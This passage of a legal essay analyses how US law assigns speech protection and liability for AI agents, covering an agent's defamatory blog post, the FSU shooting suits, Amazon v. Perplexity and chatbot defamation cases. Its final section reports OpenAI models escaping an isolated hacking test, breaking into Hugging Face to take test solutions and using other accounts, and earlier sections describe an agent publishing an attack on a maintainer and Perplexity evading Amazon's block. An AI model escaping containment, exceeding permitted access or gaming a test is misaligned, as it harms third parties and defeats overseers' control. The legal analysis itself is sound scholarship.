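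In *Speech In, Speech Out*, James Grimmelmann, another law professor, warns against sorting outputs by type. He imagines a robot that controls a light bulb. A kitchen bulb expresses nothing, but two lanterns in a Boston church were once used to signal that the British were coming by sea, and sailors can use a lamp to send orders in Morse code. Treating all light as speech would be just as wrong, because the energy rules that drove old-fashioned bulbs off the market would then be a free-speech issue. So a court has to ask what an output was doing on a particular occasion, and what the law in question is meant to control.

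MJ Rathbun's article shows why the second half of that question matters. The agent published it by tool call, so in a narrow sense its output operated a system, just as the refund did. But this system was for showing words to people, and a defamation suit over the article would be about those words, and therefore about speech. If thousands of automatic uploads had strained GitHub's computers and a state had limited the number per hour, whatever they contained, the law would have been about the uploads. The reader-or-machine test therefore handles the case fairly well as long as the court looks past the tool call to its effect, but it doesn't settle whose speech the article was.

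### Words that form part of a crime

Some words, such as a blackmailer's letter or an offer of a bribe, get no protection because they are how somebody commits a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), the Supreme Court let Missouri stop a union from picketing an ice company because the picketing was meant to force the company into an illegal agreement not to sell to non-union pedlars. *When Speech Is Not “Speech”* (2017) defends a broader version of this idea. It argues that the First Amendment exists to serve self-government, and that many uses of language clearly have nothing to do with that.

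This approach works well for AI agents that break the law. When an agent hacks into a rival's email, it issues commands made of text, which might have some value as speech to a programmer. A judge doesn't need to weigh that value, because issuing the commands is how the agent commits the break-in. The approach needs a limit, because a legislature could otherwise make it a crime to insult the governor and then treat every insult as part of a crime. Courts therefore have to find some harm other than the message's power to persuade or offend.

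Shambaugh describes the article as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. If a person had written it, that motive would not have made it criminal. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court protected activists' right to hand out leaflets in an estate agent's home suburb to pressure him into changing how he did business.

False statements of fact are different, because defamation is a civil wrong that consists entirely of words. Shambaugh says the agent's posts contained obvious inventions, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that a defendant in a defamation case need not have written or said anything herself. The accusation of prejudice is closer to an opinion, which American law protects strongly. Shambaugh would also have to prove fault, which is hard when nobody meant to publish anything about him. This analysis would be the same if a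 person had written the posts, so it doesn't address what was new about the incident.

### The Florida State University suits

Cases are harder when a person commits a crime after talking to a chatbot. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, who has pleaded not guilty. Plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack.

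Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died, sued OpenAI and the accused student in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. More suits followed in July. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reports that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

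According to Law360, OpenAI denies that it could have known the gunman's plans and argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. Several free-speech precedents also help OpenAI. ChatGPT's answers were text for a reader, and on any account of the events a human being read them, made a decision and acted, much like the cook with the recipe in *Corley*. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for encouraging crime only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Requiring chatbots to withhold every fact a criminal could use would also deprive many harmless people of ordinary information.

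The plaintiffs can also cite a precedent, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the argument, that it meant to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession and will surely argue that this distinguishes the case. But a publisher sells the same book to readers it never meets, whereas ChatGPT composes each answer for one person, with access to the earlier conversation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports Joshi's reply that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct.

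Her argument seems stronger for some claims than for others. The claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer a factual question is about what it said, while the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone is about what the company did with information it already had. Banks have to report suspicious payments, and no one thinks this censors their customers. The alert claim is harder to make under ordinary tort law, which generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. Such a duty would also give AI companies a strong reason to monitor private conversations, and most of the people they flagged would be harmless.

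No judge appears to have ruled yet on OpenAI's requests to dismiss these suits. The latest ruling in the wider dispute, the September order that returned Florida's own case to state court, was about jurisdiction, not speech (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Florida's attorney general also opened a criminal investigation in April. He has said ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. Because it isn't, prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI or someone who works there committed a crime.

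### What the human contributed

Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California who studies technology, wants courts to start with the human, and her essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute borrows a test from copyright law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and listed his AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2025 that only humans can be authors. Crawford imagines Thaler telling the same system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and leaving it to choose the targets, write the attacks and post them by the thousand. If a state banned such campaigns, he could claim that the ban violated free speech.

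The Copyright Office looks at two factors. The first is how much, and what kind of, creative work a human contributed. In the 1880s, a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that the camera was the picture's author. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had chosen Wilde's pose and costume. Only describing what a work should look like is not enough. The second factor is whether the human could predict the result. A digital paintbrush puts colour where the artist moves it, but an image generator can produce different pictures from the same request.

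Under Crawford's version, a journalist who writes a column and has AI tighten the prose is clearly speaking. An artist who generates hundreds of images and arranges some of them is speaking only through the selection and arrangement. A campaign worker who releases a swarm of agents with one general instruction is not speaking at all.

On the deployer's account, MJ Rathbun's article would easily fail this test. The deployer gave the agent a personality and an instruction to blog, but had never heard of the quarrel with Shambaugh until the agent reported it, and could not have predicted the article. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published a second false story about Shambaugh when it covered the incident with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. That story would probably pass, at least in part, because journalists chose the subject and published it under their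 own names. They also withdrew it, whereas the agent's article stayed up even after the agent had apologised.

Crawford's test also gives the deployer a reason not to claim free-speech protection. To claim it, the deployer would have to show a real contribution to the article, which is what Shambaugh would want to prove if he sued.

The test is weak because copyright and free speech protect different things. Copyright gives an author control over particular wording, so it matters who chose the words. Free speech stops the government from suppressing messages, including ones the speaker took from someone else. A woman who photocopies the Declaration of Independence and hands it out in the street has contributed nothing original, but the police can't take her copies away because they dislike the text. If the deployer had told the agent to write an attack on Shambaugh and then read and approved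 it, most people would say the deployer was speaking. Under a strict copyright test, the deployer might not count as the speaker, having only described what the article should do.

Crawford softens the test with presumptions. Someone who can produce drafts, prompts or chat logs would count as a speaker unless the other side showed that the human role was too remote or a pretence. The presumption would be reversed for material that appears faster than any human could oversee. This approach would help the person who orders and approves an attack, though it moves the test somewhat away from copyright law.

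### Proving that a human wrote it

In *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* (2026), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the main problem with such a rule would be applying it. Branum accepts that a court hearing a single lawsuit can examine prompts, edits and logs, but a platform with millions of posts often has only the text and can rarely tell from it who the author was.

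The available tools don't solve this. OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text in 2023 because it was inaccurate, and researchers have found that such detectors are especially likely to wrongly flag text by people writing in their second language. Digital signatures can record how a file has changed but not whether anyone endorses its contents. A credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may post text straight from a model.

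Platforms have little reason today to sort machine-written text from human writing. Branum expects that to change if machine-written text loses constitutional protection, because a state could then forbid platforms to carry it, and Congress or the courts might remove platforms' Section 230 immunity for it. A platform that couldn't tell the difference would be tempted to delete anything doubtful, including a careful essay by a foreign student whose English had triggered a detector. Or it might settle for an easier check and make every user prove that they are human. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, already scans irises for this purpose and says it has verified nearly 18 million people. Such records can leak. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that a breach may have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents users had submitted in disputes about their age.

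Courts might not strike down a humans-only rule for social media. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in Texas. Because children have no right to the material, the Court treated the burden on adults as a side effect and applied only intermediate scrutiny. Branum fears that a state could defend a humans-only rule in the same way, by arguing that machines have no right to post and that the inconvenience to everyone else is incidental.

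Shambaugh's investigation is good evidence for Branum's argument. He had public activity records, volunteers and a statement from the deployer, yet he still resorted to comparing apostrophes and put the chance of a human author at 5%. People also mistake humans for bots. Shambaugh cites an estimate by Tsinghua University researchers that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, came from humans posing as bots.

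Crawford's presumption about volume answers part of the objection, because a platform can see that an account posts 5,000 times a day without knowing who wrote each post. But the presumption would not cover an agent that publishes a single damaging article.

Branum would drop the question of authorship and ask whose rights a law burdens and whether the burden is justified. This seems the better starting point for most laws, partly because it fits what the court did in *Corley*. If Shambaugh won damages for a false statement, the judgment would burden one deployer, who could argue that the statement was true or only an opinion. A rule that made everyone on GitHub prove they were human before commenting would burden millions of people who had nothing to do with the article.

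Shambaugh wants something in between, a way to trace every agent to the person who runs it. Deployers would then lose their anonymity, which American courts take seriously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected Margaret McIntyre's right to hand out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. But McIntyre had written her leaflets herself, and a deployer who hasn't read their agent's article has a much weaker claim to publish it anonymously.

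## Which person answers for what an AI agent does

Even if Shambaugh learned who ran the agent that attacked him, he would still have several possible defendants. Several companies supplied the models behind the article, somebody else wrote the program that ran them, and the deployer told the agent to blog. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle which of them is responsible, because a tool has a maker and an owner as well as a user. The most important American ruling on this question so far is about shopping on Amazon.

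### How Comet shops

In October 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, made its web browser Comet available to everyone. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can search an online shop, compare products and buy one.

Suppose a woman who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant for a kettle under $40. Her browser loads a page of kettles from Amazon. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page, with her request, to Perplexity's servers. Software there selects the next step, such as clicking on the third kettle, and sends the instruction back to her computer. The Assistant clicks, her browser requests the next page from Amazon, and the process repeats. The instructions come from Perplexity's servers, but every request that reaches Amazon comes from her computer. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's 69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Amazon's own expert conceded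 there were "no direct requests from Perplexity".

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that identifies a browser) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon then blocked Comet by its technical "fingerprint", and Perplexity released an update to get round the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) also complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Perplexity thought Amazon was really worried that its shoppers would see fewer adverts.

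Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and a similar California statute. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information as a result. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

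On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She thought the question was close. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, she reasoned that the shoppers had let the Assistant into their password-protected accounts but Amazon had not. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

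### Why the user "accesses" Amazon

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" A news report on Stockopedia quotes both remarks.

The panel's decision of August 4 settled the case on the meaning of "accesses", so it did not answer Hinderaker. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), access means entering a computer system or part of one. The judges found that Perplexity's own servers did not communicate with Amazon's, then considered whether Perplexity entered through the Assistant. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies. However advanced the Assistant was, the court wrote, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." It was the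 user who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

This reasoning has a gap, because even if the Assistant is a tool and can't be the intruder, Perplexity could still have been the one using it, as a burglar uses a drill to open a safe. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose description of the technology the judges adopted, calls the ruling common sense. The court's reasoning is convincing for a shopper who asks for a kettle and watches the Assistant find one. It would be less convincing for an agent that ran for a week on a vague instruction while a company's servers chose every site it visited.

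The older cases supported both sides. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but it mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge refused to apply the hacking law to a browser extension that collected data already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, since it clicks and buys, but Perplexity's servers had no more direct contact with the website than BrandTotal's did.

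The court also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same words to define crimes and civil claims. If Perplexity were liable for hacking, customers who helped it gain access might be guilty of a crime. The California claim also failed. The California statute defines access more broadly, but the judges held that liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access.

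Amazon also fell short on the rest of the test for an injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the court found Amazon's evidence of lasting harm weak and abstract. For example, Amazon had claimed that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price.

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, such as tort. It added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The court was also only predicting, on an early record, that Amazon would probably lose its hacking claims.

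The decision depends on which computer contacts Amazon, so a small change in engineering could reverse it. If another company offered the same service but ran the browser on its own servers, that company might be the one accessing Amazon, even though the same woman typed the same request and received the same kettle. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) already advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. It is reasonable to examine which computer made the connection under a law against breaking into computers. But it would be a poor way to decide who pays for the wrong kettle, since the choice of machine leaves neither the shopper nor Amazon worse off.

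### Amazon turns to contract

On August 18, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

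Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon can prove that they did, the August ruling loses its main factual basis, although Amazon would have to explain its expert's earlier concession. The court does not seem to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

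Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use those details without seeing them. Constantin observes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

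Contract law can work well against unwanted software. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had not broken the hacking law by collecting public LinkedIn pages. LinkedIn then showed that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. But hiQ was itself bound by that agreement, whereas on the Ninth Circuit's account of Perplexity's Comet, the shopper is the one who visits Amazon and has agreed to its conditions. Amazon could sue the shopper, but few retailers want to sue their customers. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the conditions, or had wrongly led shoppers to break them.

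The ruling could therefore leave the users it was meant to protect liable for breach of contract. They are probably safe from the hacking law, because *Van Buren* held that a person who may enter part of a computer doesn't break that law by doing so for an improper purpose. But Eric Goldman worries that websites will respond to the ruling with more restrictive terms, and that people who haven't studied those terms will become liable for ordinary browsing.

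### When the provider becomes the actor

Goldman adds a broader criticism to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). He reads the opinion as an invitation to examine exactly what a provider does for its users. In his view, a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" becomes the one who acts. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

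He compares two older disputes. Cablevision, a cable company, let customers record television programmes on equipment kept on its own premises. Copyright owners sued, and in 2008 an appeals court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. The court saw a significant difference between asking an employee to copy something and commanding a machine that automatically obeys.

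An AI agent is somewhere between that employee and that machine. A Cablevision customer chose the programme, and the equipment recorded it. A Comet user who asks for "a good kettle under $40" chooses only a goal, and Perplexity's software chooses the kettle. The comparison with Cablevision therefore helps Perplexity more on the question of who went to Amazon than on the question of who picked a kettle with a frayed cord.

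The other dispute is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), about software that ticket brokers used to grab seats for popular concerts. The facts are murky, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves with ongoing help from RMG, which, for instance, routed their purchases through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have limited Ticketmaster to claims against the brokers, or whether *RMG* means Amazon should beat Perplexity on other grounds.

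The second possibility seems more likely, because updating Comet to get around Amazon's block looks a lot like RMG's help with internet addresses, and no shopper asked for either. A court could hold that the shopper visits the store while Perplexity answers for disguising the visit. This division would make Goldman's line a little easier to see, because each party would be responsible for the steps it decided on.

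### Developer, deployer and user

Perplexity both supplies the software and runs the service, so the Ninth Circuit had only two candidates to answer for the agent's actions, but there are often more. Suppose a software company builds a purchasing agent on another developer's model and sells it to the kettle shop. The shop's owner asks it to find out what a rival pays for kettles, expecting it to look at public websites. The agent instead guesses the password to the rival's email, reads the invoices and reports the price.

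Control is a good place to start because it shows who could have prevented the break-in. The developer trained the model and could have made it less willing to guess passwords. The software company, as deployer, gave the agent a tool for logging in to outside accounts and could have limited the tool to sites the shop already used. The owner worded her request and could have stopped the agent only if she was watching. As in agency law, a court should count control that a party had but didn't use.

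Authorization works differently, because one person's permission can't replace another's. Although the owner permitted research, the rival gave no permission at all. Judge Chesney made the same distinction when she held that shoppers' consent could not replace Amazon's. The owner would be the obvious defendant if she had typed "get into her email". The software company could reply that the owner used its product for something the company prohibited, but that reply is weak if the product made no attempt to refuse.

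A developer can also foresee mistakes that would surprise any individual user. Suppose the agent tries a stranger's password once in 10,000 tasks. A shop that gives it 20 tasks a week will probably never see this. A developer whose model handles a million such tasks a day will see it about 100 times daily, if it looks. This difference matters in California, where AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

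Responsibility depends partly on what each party relied on. If the software company advertised an agent that works unattended, the owner had good reason not to watch it, and the company can't fairly blame her for that. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon made a related point about Comet, noting that Perplexity has described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The owner's position would be worse if the agent had asked her to approve each login and she had switched that request off.

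In this example the software company should probably pay first, because it supplied the dangerous tool and knew what customers would use it for. The developer should share the cost if its own tests had revealed the behaviour. The owner has the best defence, though she would lose it if she kept using the agent after learning how it got the price. The rival wouldn't have to prove that she relied on anybody, and she shouldn't have to sort out the contracts between the people who chose the agent, because she had no part in that choice.

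### Who would pay for a safety check

Making the user liable for everything an agent does could cause problems, though it may seem simpler because she decided to use the agent.

Suppose one in 100 purchases by a shopping agent goes wrong and costs $500. The expected loss is then $5 per purchase. The developer could add an automatic check that costs $0.50 per purchase and prevents $4 of that loss. The user could instead review each purchase herself, which would take $6 worth of her time and prevent $4.50 of the loss.

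| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining expected loss | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Developer's check | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| User's review | $6.00 | $0.50 | $6.50 |

The developer's check is the best choice. A test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 can lead to the same answer in American negligence law. Under this test, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent, so a developer that leaves out the check is careless, but a user who skips the review is not.

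Now suppose the law makes the user bear the whole loss. She won't spend $6 to save $4.50, so she doesn't review her purchases. The developer could prevent $4 of loss for $0.50, but the $4 isn't its money, so it has no direct reason to add the check. Neither takes any precaution, so every purchase costs $5 when it could have cost $1.50.

An economist would reply that users can pay for the check. It is worth $4 to the user and costs the developer $0.50, so both gain at any price in between. If the developer charges an extra $1, the user's total cost falls from $5 to $2, and the developer makes $0.50 per purchase. A developer that refused to offer the check would lose customers to one that did. This follows Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain easily will arrange sensible precautions, whoever bears the loss.

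The reply is correct if users know the risk. The check removes four-fifths of the loss, so a user will pay $0.50 for it only if she thinks she is losing at least $0.625 a purchase. If she guesses $0.60, she will value the check at $0.48 and turn it down, although it would save her $4. Most shoppers will badly misjudge an error that happens once in 100 purchases. They also can't tell whether a developer's check works, so a competitor could sell them a useless one for less.

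Businesses are better placed than shoppers to protect themselves. A retailer whose agents make 100,000 purchases a month would lose about $500,000 a month to mistakes. It would notice the loss, and it could demand the check in its contract. Leaving losses with the user is therefore easier to defend between two companies than between a company and a shopper.

If the developer were liable for everything, it would install the check and probably raise its price to cover the remaining $1 of loss. But users would have less reason to take precautions that only they can take, such as mentioning that they need a British plug. Courts can deal with this by reducing a user's compensation if she gave a careless instruction, but they shouldn't treat skipping a $6 review as a reason to reduce it.

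### Several agents, or nobody to sue

Fault can be harder to locate when several agents interact. Suppose the shop's agent orders "10" from a supplier's agent, meaning ten cartons of ten kettles. The supplier's agent reads the order as ten pallets of 100, and a third company's agent books a lorry for 1,000 kettles. Each agent might have worked correctly with a partner that used the same units, so an expert could examine all three and find no defect.

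Splitting the loss equally can remove the incentive to prevent it, even though the split seems fair. Suppose, with the same $5 loss and $0.50 check, that any one developer's check would be enough to prevent the $4. If three developers share the loss, one that adds the check saves a third of $4, or about $1.33, so the check is still worth adding. With ten developers, each would save only $0.40, less than the check costs, so none would add it. Each might also hope that another would pay for it. A court could avoid this by placing more of the loss on whoever could most easily have confirmed the units, or the companies could agree on a common order format before trading.

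It may also be hard to reconstruct what happened. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, notes that even in a case like Comet's, the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. With three agents, there may be three such sets of records. The injured person will usually need something like the European product rule that lets her recover the full amount from any liable company.

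A deployer who can't be found has even less reason to be careful. Suppose an agent's mistakes hurt strangers instead of its user, and victims identify the deployer in only one case out of 20. An expected loss of $5 to the victims then costs the deployer an expected $0.25. The $0.50 check would save the deployer only $0.20, so a selfish deployer won't buy it, however strict the law is. Raising damages twentyfold for those who are caught would restore the incentive in theory, but many of them couldn't pay.

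The victim will then look for someone else with money. If the agent used a model through a company's servers, that company probably has an account name, payment details and some record of what the agent did. It could at least identify its customer, and a court might reasonably hold it liable if it had ignored repeated complaints about the account. Making the company pay for everything an unknown customer did would be harsher, particularly when the deployer had spread the work across several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's deployer did.

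If the deployer ran a freely downloadable model at home, there may be no account to look up, and the developer can't switch the agent off. The victim will then usually bear the loss, unless a website or another business that gave the agent access was also careless. This lends some support to Amazon's argument that website owners should be able to turn away agents that don't identify themselves, even if its dispute with Perplexity is as much about adverts as safety.

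## Laws that require intent when no person intended the harm

Many laws require proof of what the defendant knew or wanted, so finding the right defendant often isn't enough. Lawyers call this a *state-of-mind requirement*. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have used for their criminal laws, defines four levels of fault. A driver who aims his car at a cyclist acts with purpose. If he only wants to get past her but is practically certain that he will hit her, he acts with knowledge. If he realises there is a serious risk of hitting her and drives on anyway, he is reckless. Negligence is the only level that doesn't depend on what he was actually thinking. He is negligent if he misses a risk that a reasonable driver would have seen.

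These levels are hard to apply when a person gives an AI agent a goal and the agent picks the steps. If a step causes harm, the person didn't choose it, and the law doesn't recognise the agent that chose it as having a mind.

Intent requirements cause trouble for every framing. The medium framing treats the company as the speaker, but usually nobody at the company has read the false sentence, let alone known that it was false. Under the actor framing, a court has to find intent in the AI system or dismiss the claim. The product framing avoids the problem where product liability law applies, because a product can be defective whatever its maker intended. But calling an AI system a product doesn't help a prosecutor prove the intent that a hacking statute requires.

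The results differ a great deal between areas of American law.

| Area of law | What the victim or prosecutor must prove | Whose mind or conduct counts | If only the system selected the harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | For a public figure, that the defendant knew of the falsehood or recklessly disregarded the truth; for a private person, generally at least carelessness | The people responsible for the publication | A public figure usually loses unless someone responsible knew of the problem; a private person must show careless design or a careless response to complaints |
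| Computer intrusion | Usually intentional access without authorization | The person or company that gained access | A charge probably fails unless someone meant the system to break in or deliberately avoided finding out |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable harm | Each developer, deployer or user with a duty of care | The claim can succeed if a sensible precaution would have prevented the step |
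| Strict product liability | A defect that caused harm of a kind the law covers, with no state of mind | The maker or seller | The system's choice is no excuse, but the victim still has to prove the defect |

### What the company knew about a false statement

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official must prove *actual malice* to win a libel case. Later cases extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Court wanted people to be able to speak about public figures without fearing liability for an honest mistake.

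When the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must prove the state of mind of the particular people responsible for the publication. This is manageable in a case against a newspaper, where a reporter wrote the story and an editor approved it, but normally no person writes or approves a chatbot's answer.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, faced this rule when he sued OpenAI in Georgia. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely replied that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl already knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and within 90 minutes he knew it had done so here. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence but before trial.

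She gave several independent reasons in her order, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He also admitted he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew ChatGPT would invent things. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error no matter how hard it had tried to avoid them. The ABA Journal reports that she would have ruled for OpenAI even if it had been negligent, because Walters was a public figure. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) quotes a version of the public-figure test that required him to show that OpenAI knew the statements were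 false or "was aware of the likelihood" that it was circulating false information. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters didn't contest the evidence.

The ruling depends on the difference between knowing that a system makes errors and knowing about a particular error. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day about real people and invents an accusation in one of every 10,000. Its developer can be almost certain that it will make about 100 false accusations a day, but doesn't know whom they will be about. Every newspaper also knows that it will print some errors, and Cason was surely right that this alone isn't negligence. But as a result, a public figure can hardly ever prove actual malice the first time a chatbot invents something about him.

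Austin and Levy think this kind of uncertainty means the output isn't the company's speech. If they are right, OpenAI couldn't have used the actual malice rule, which exists to protect speech.

A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) defends Cason's decision as good policy because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing errors. A newspaper that reprints a chatbot's libel would still be easier to sue. Goldman considers Walters' case terrible but sees two problems with the reasoning. First, if warnings are enough, nobody will win one of these lawsuits. Second, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that a court will use to judge it.

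Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has a better case because he complained to Google before its AI tools made the statements he is suing over. He alleges that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He tagged Google's chief executive in a public post about it, and an employee who had tried to help him later wrote that she had failed and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 statements in his suit came after both letters, and they include invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't contend that any of them is true.

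Some of Starbuck's evidence of malice comes from the AI's output. He alleges that it included an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and another that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe these admissions but disbelieve everything else in the AI's output.

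In July, Judge Meghan Adams let both allegations stand in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible at this stage. She thought it possible that the AI could examine its own design and accurately report what it found, though she called the theory "sensational". Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, discussing the case for the Hoover Institution, describe Delaware's standard as unusually permissive.

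The confession is poor evidence because a language model generates likely text, and a user who presses it about bias may well get an admission whether or not the bias exists. Unless Google had connected the model to its usage records, it had no way to count the users, so the exact figure may be fabricated, like the criminal record. It is even harder to see how the model could have had information about what Google's executives wanted.

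The letters are much better evidence, because a person presumably read them. If somebody responsible for the AI learned that it was inventing crimes and left it unchanged, a jury could find that this person knew it would invent more. Starbuck would still have to identify that person. Google argued that its lawyers don't run its AI, but Adams noted that there is little case law applying the rule to AI, and she wouldn't rule out the legal department. The court also hasn't seen the letters. A complaint about an invented assault wouldn't prove that anyone expected the system to invent a shooting two months later.

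Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6 riot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His case against Google may therefore be the first in which a public figure gets to question a company's employees about what they did after he complained. If that happens, the employees' emails will probably matter much more than the confession.

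### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, called ExploitGym, gives a model real software vulnerabilities and asks it to exploit them. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test in an isolated environment, without the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting attacks, to measure the most they could do.

The models got out of the test environment on July 9. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took test solutions from its production database. OpenAI's evidence suggests the models were single-mindedly trying to solve the test. The instructions called for advanced hacking, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

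*AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's analysis (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), reports that the intrusion involved roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A week later, the company said the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

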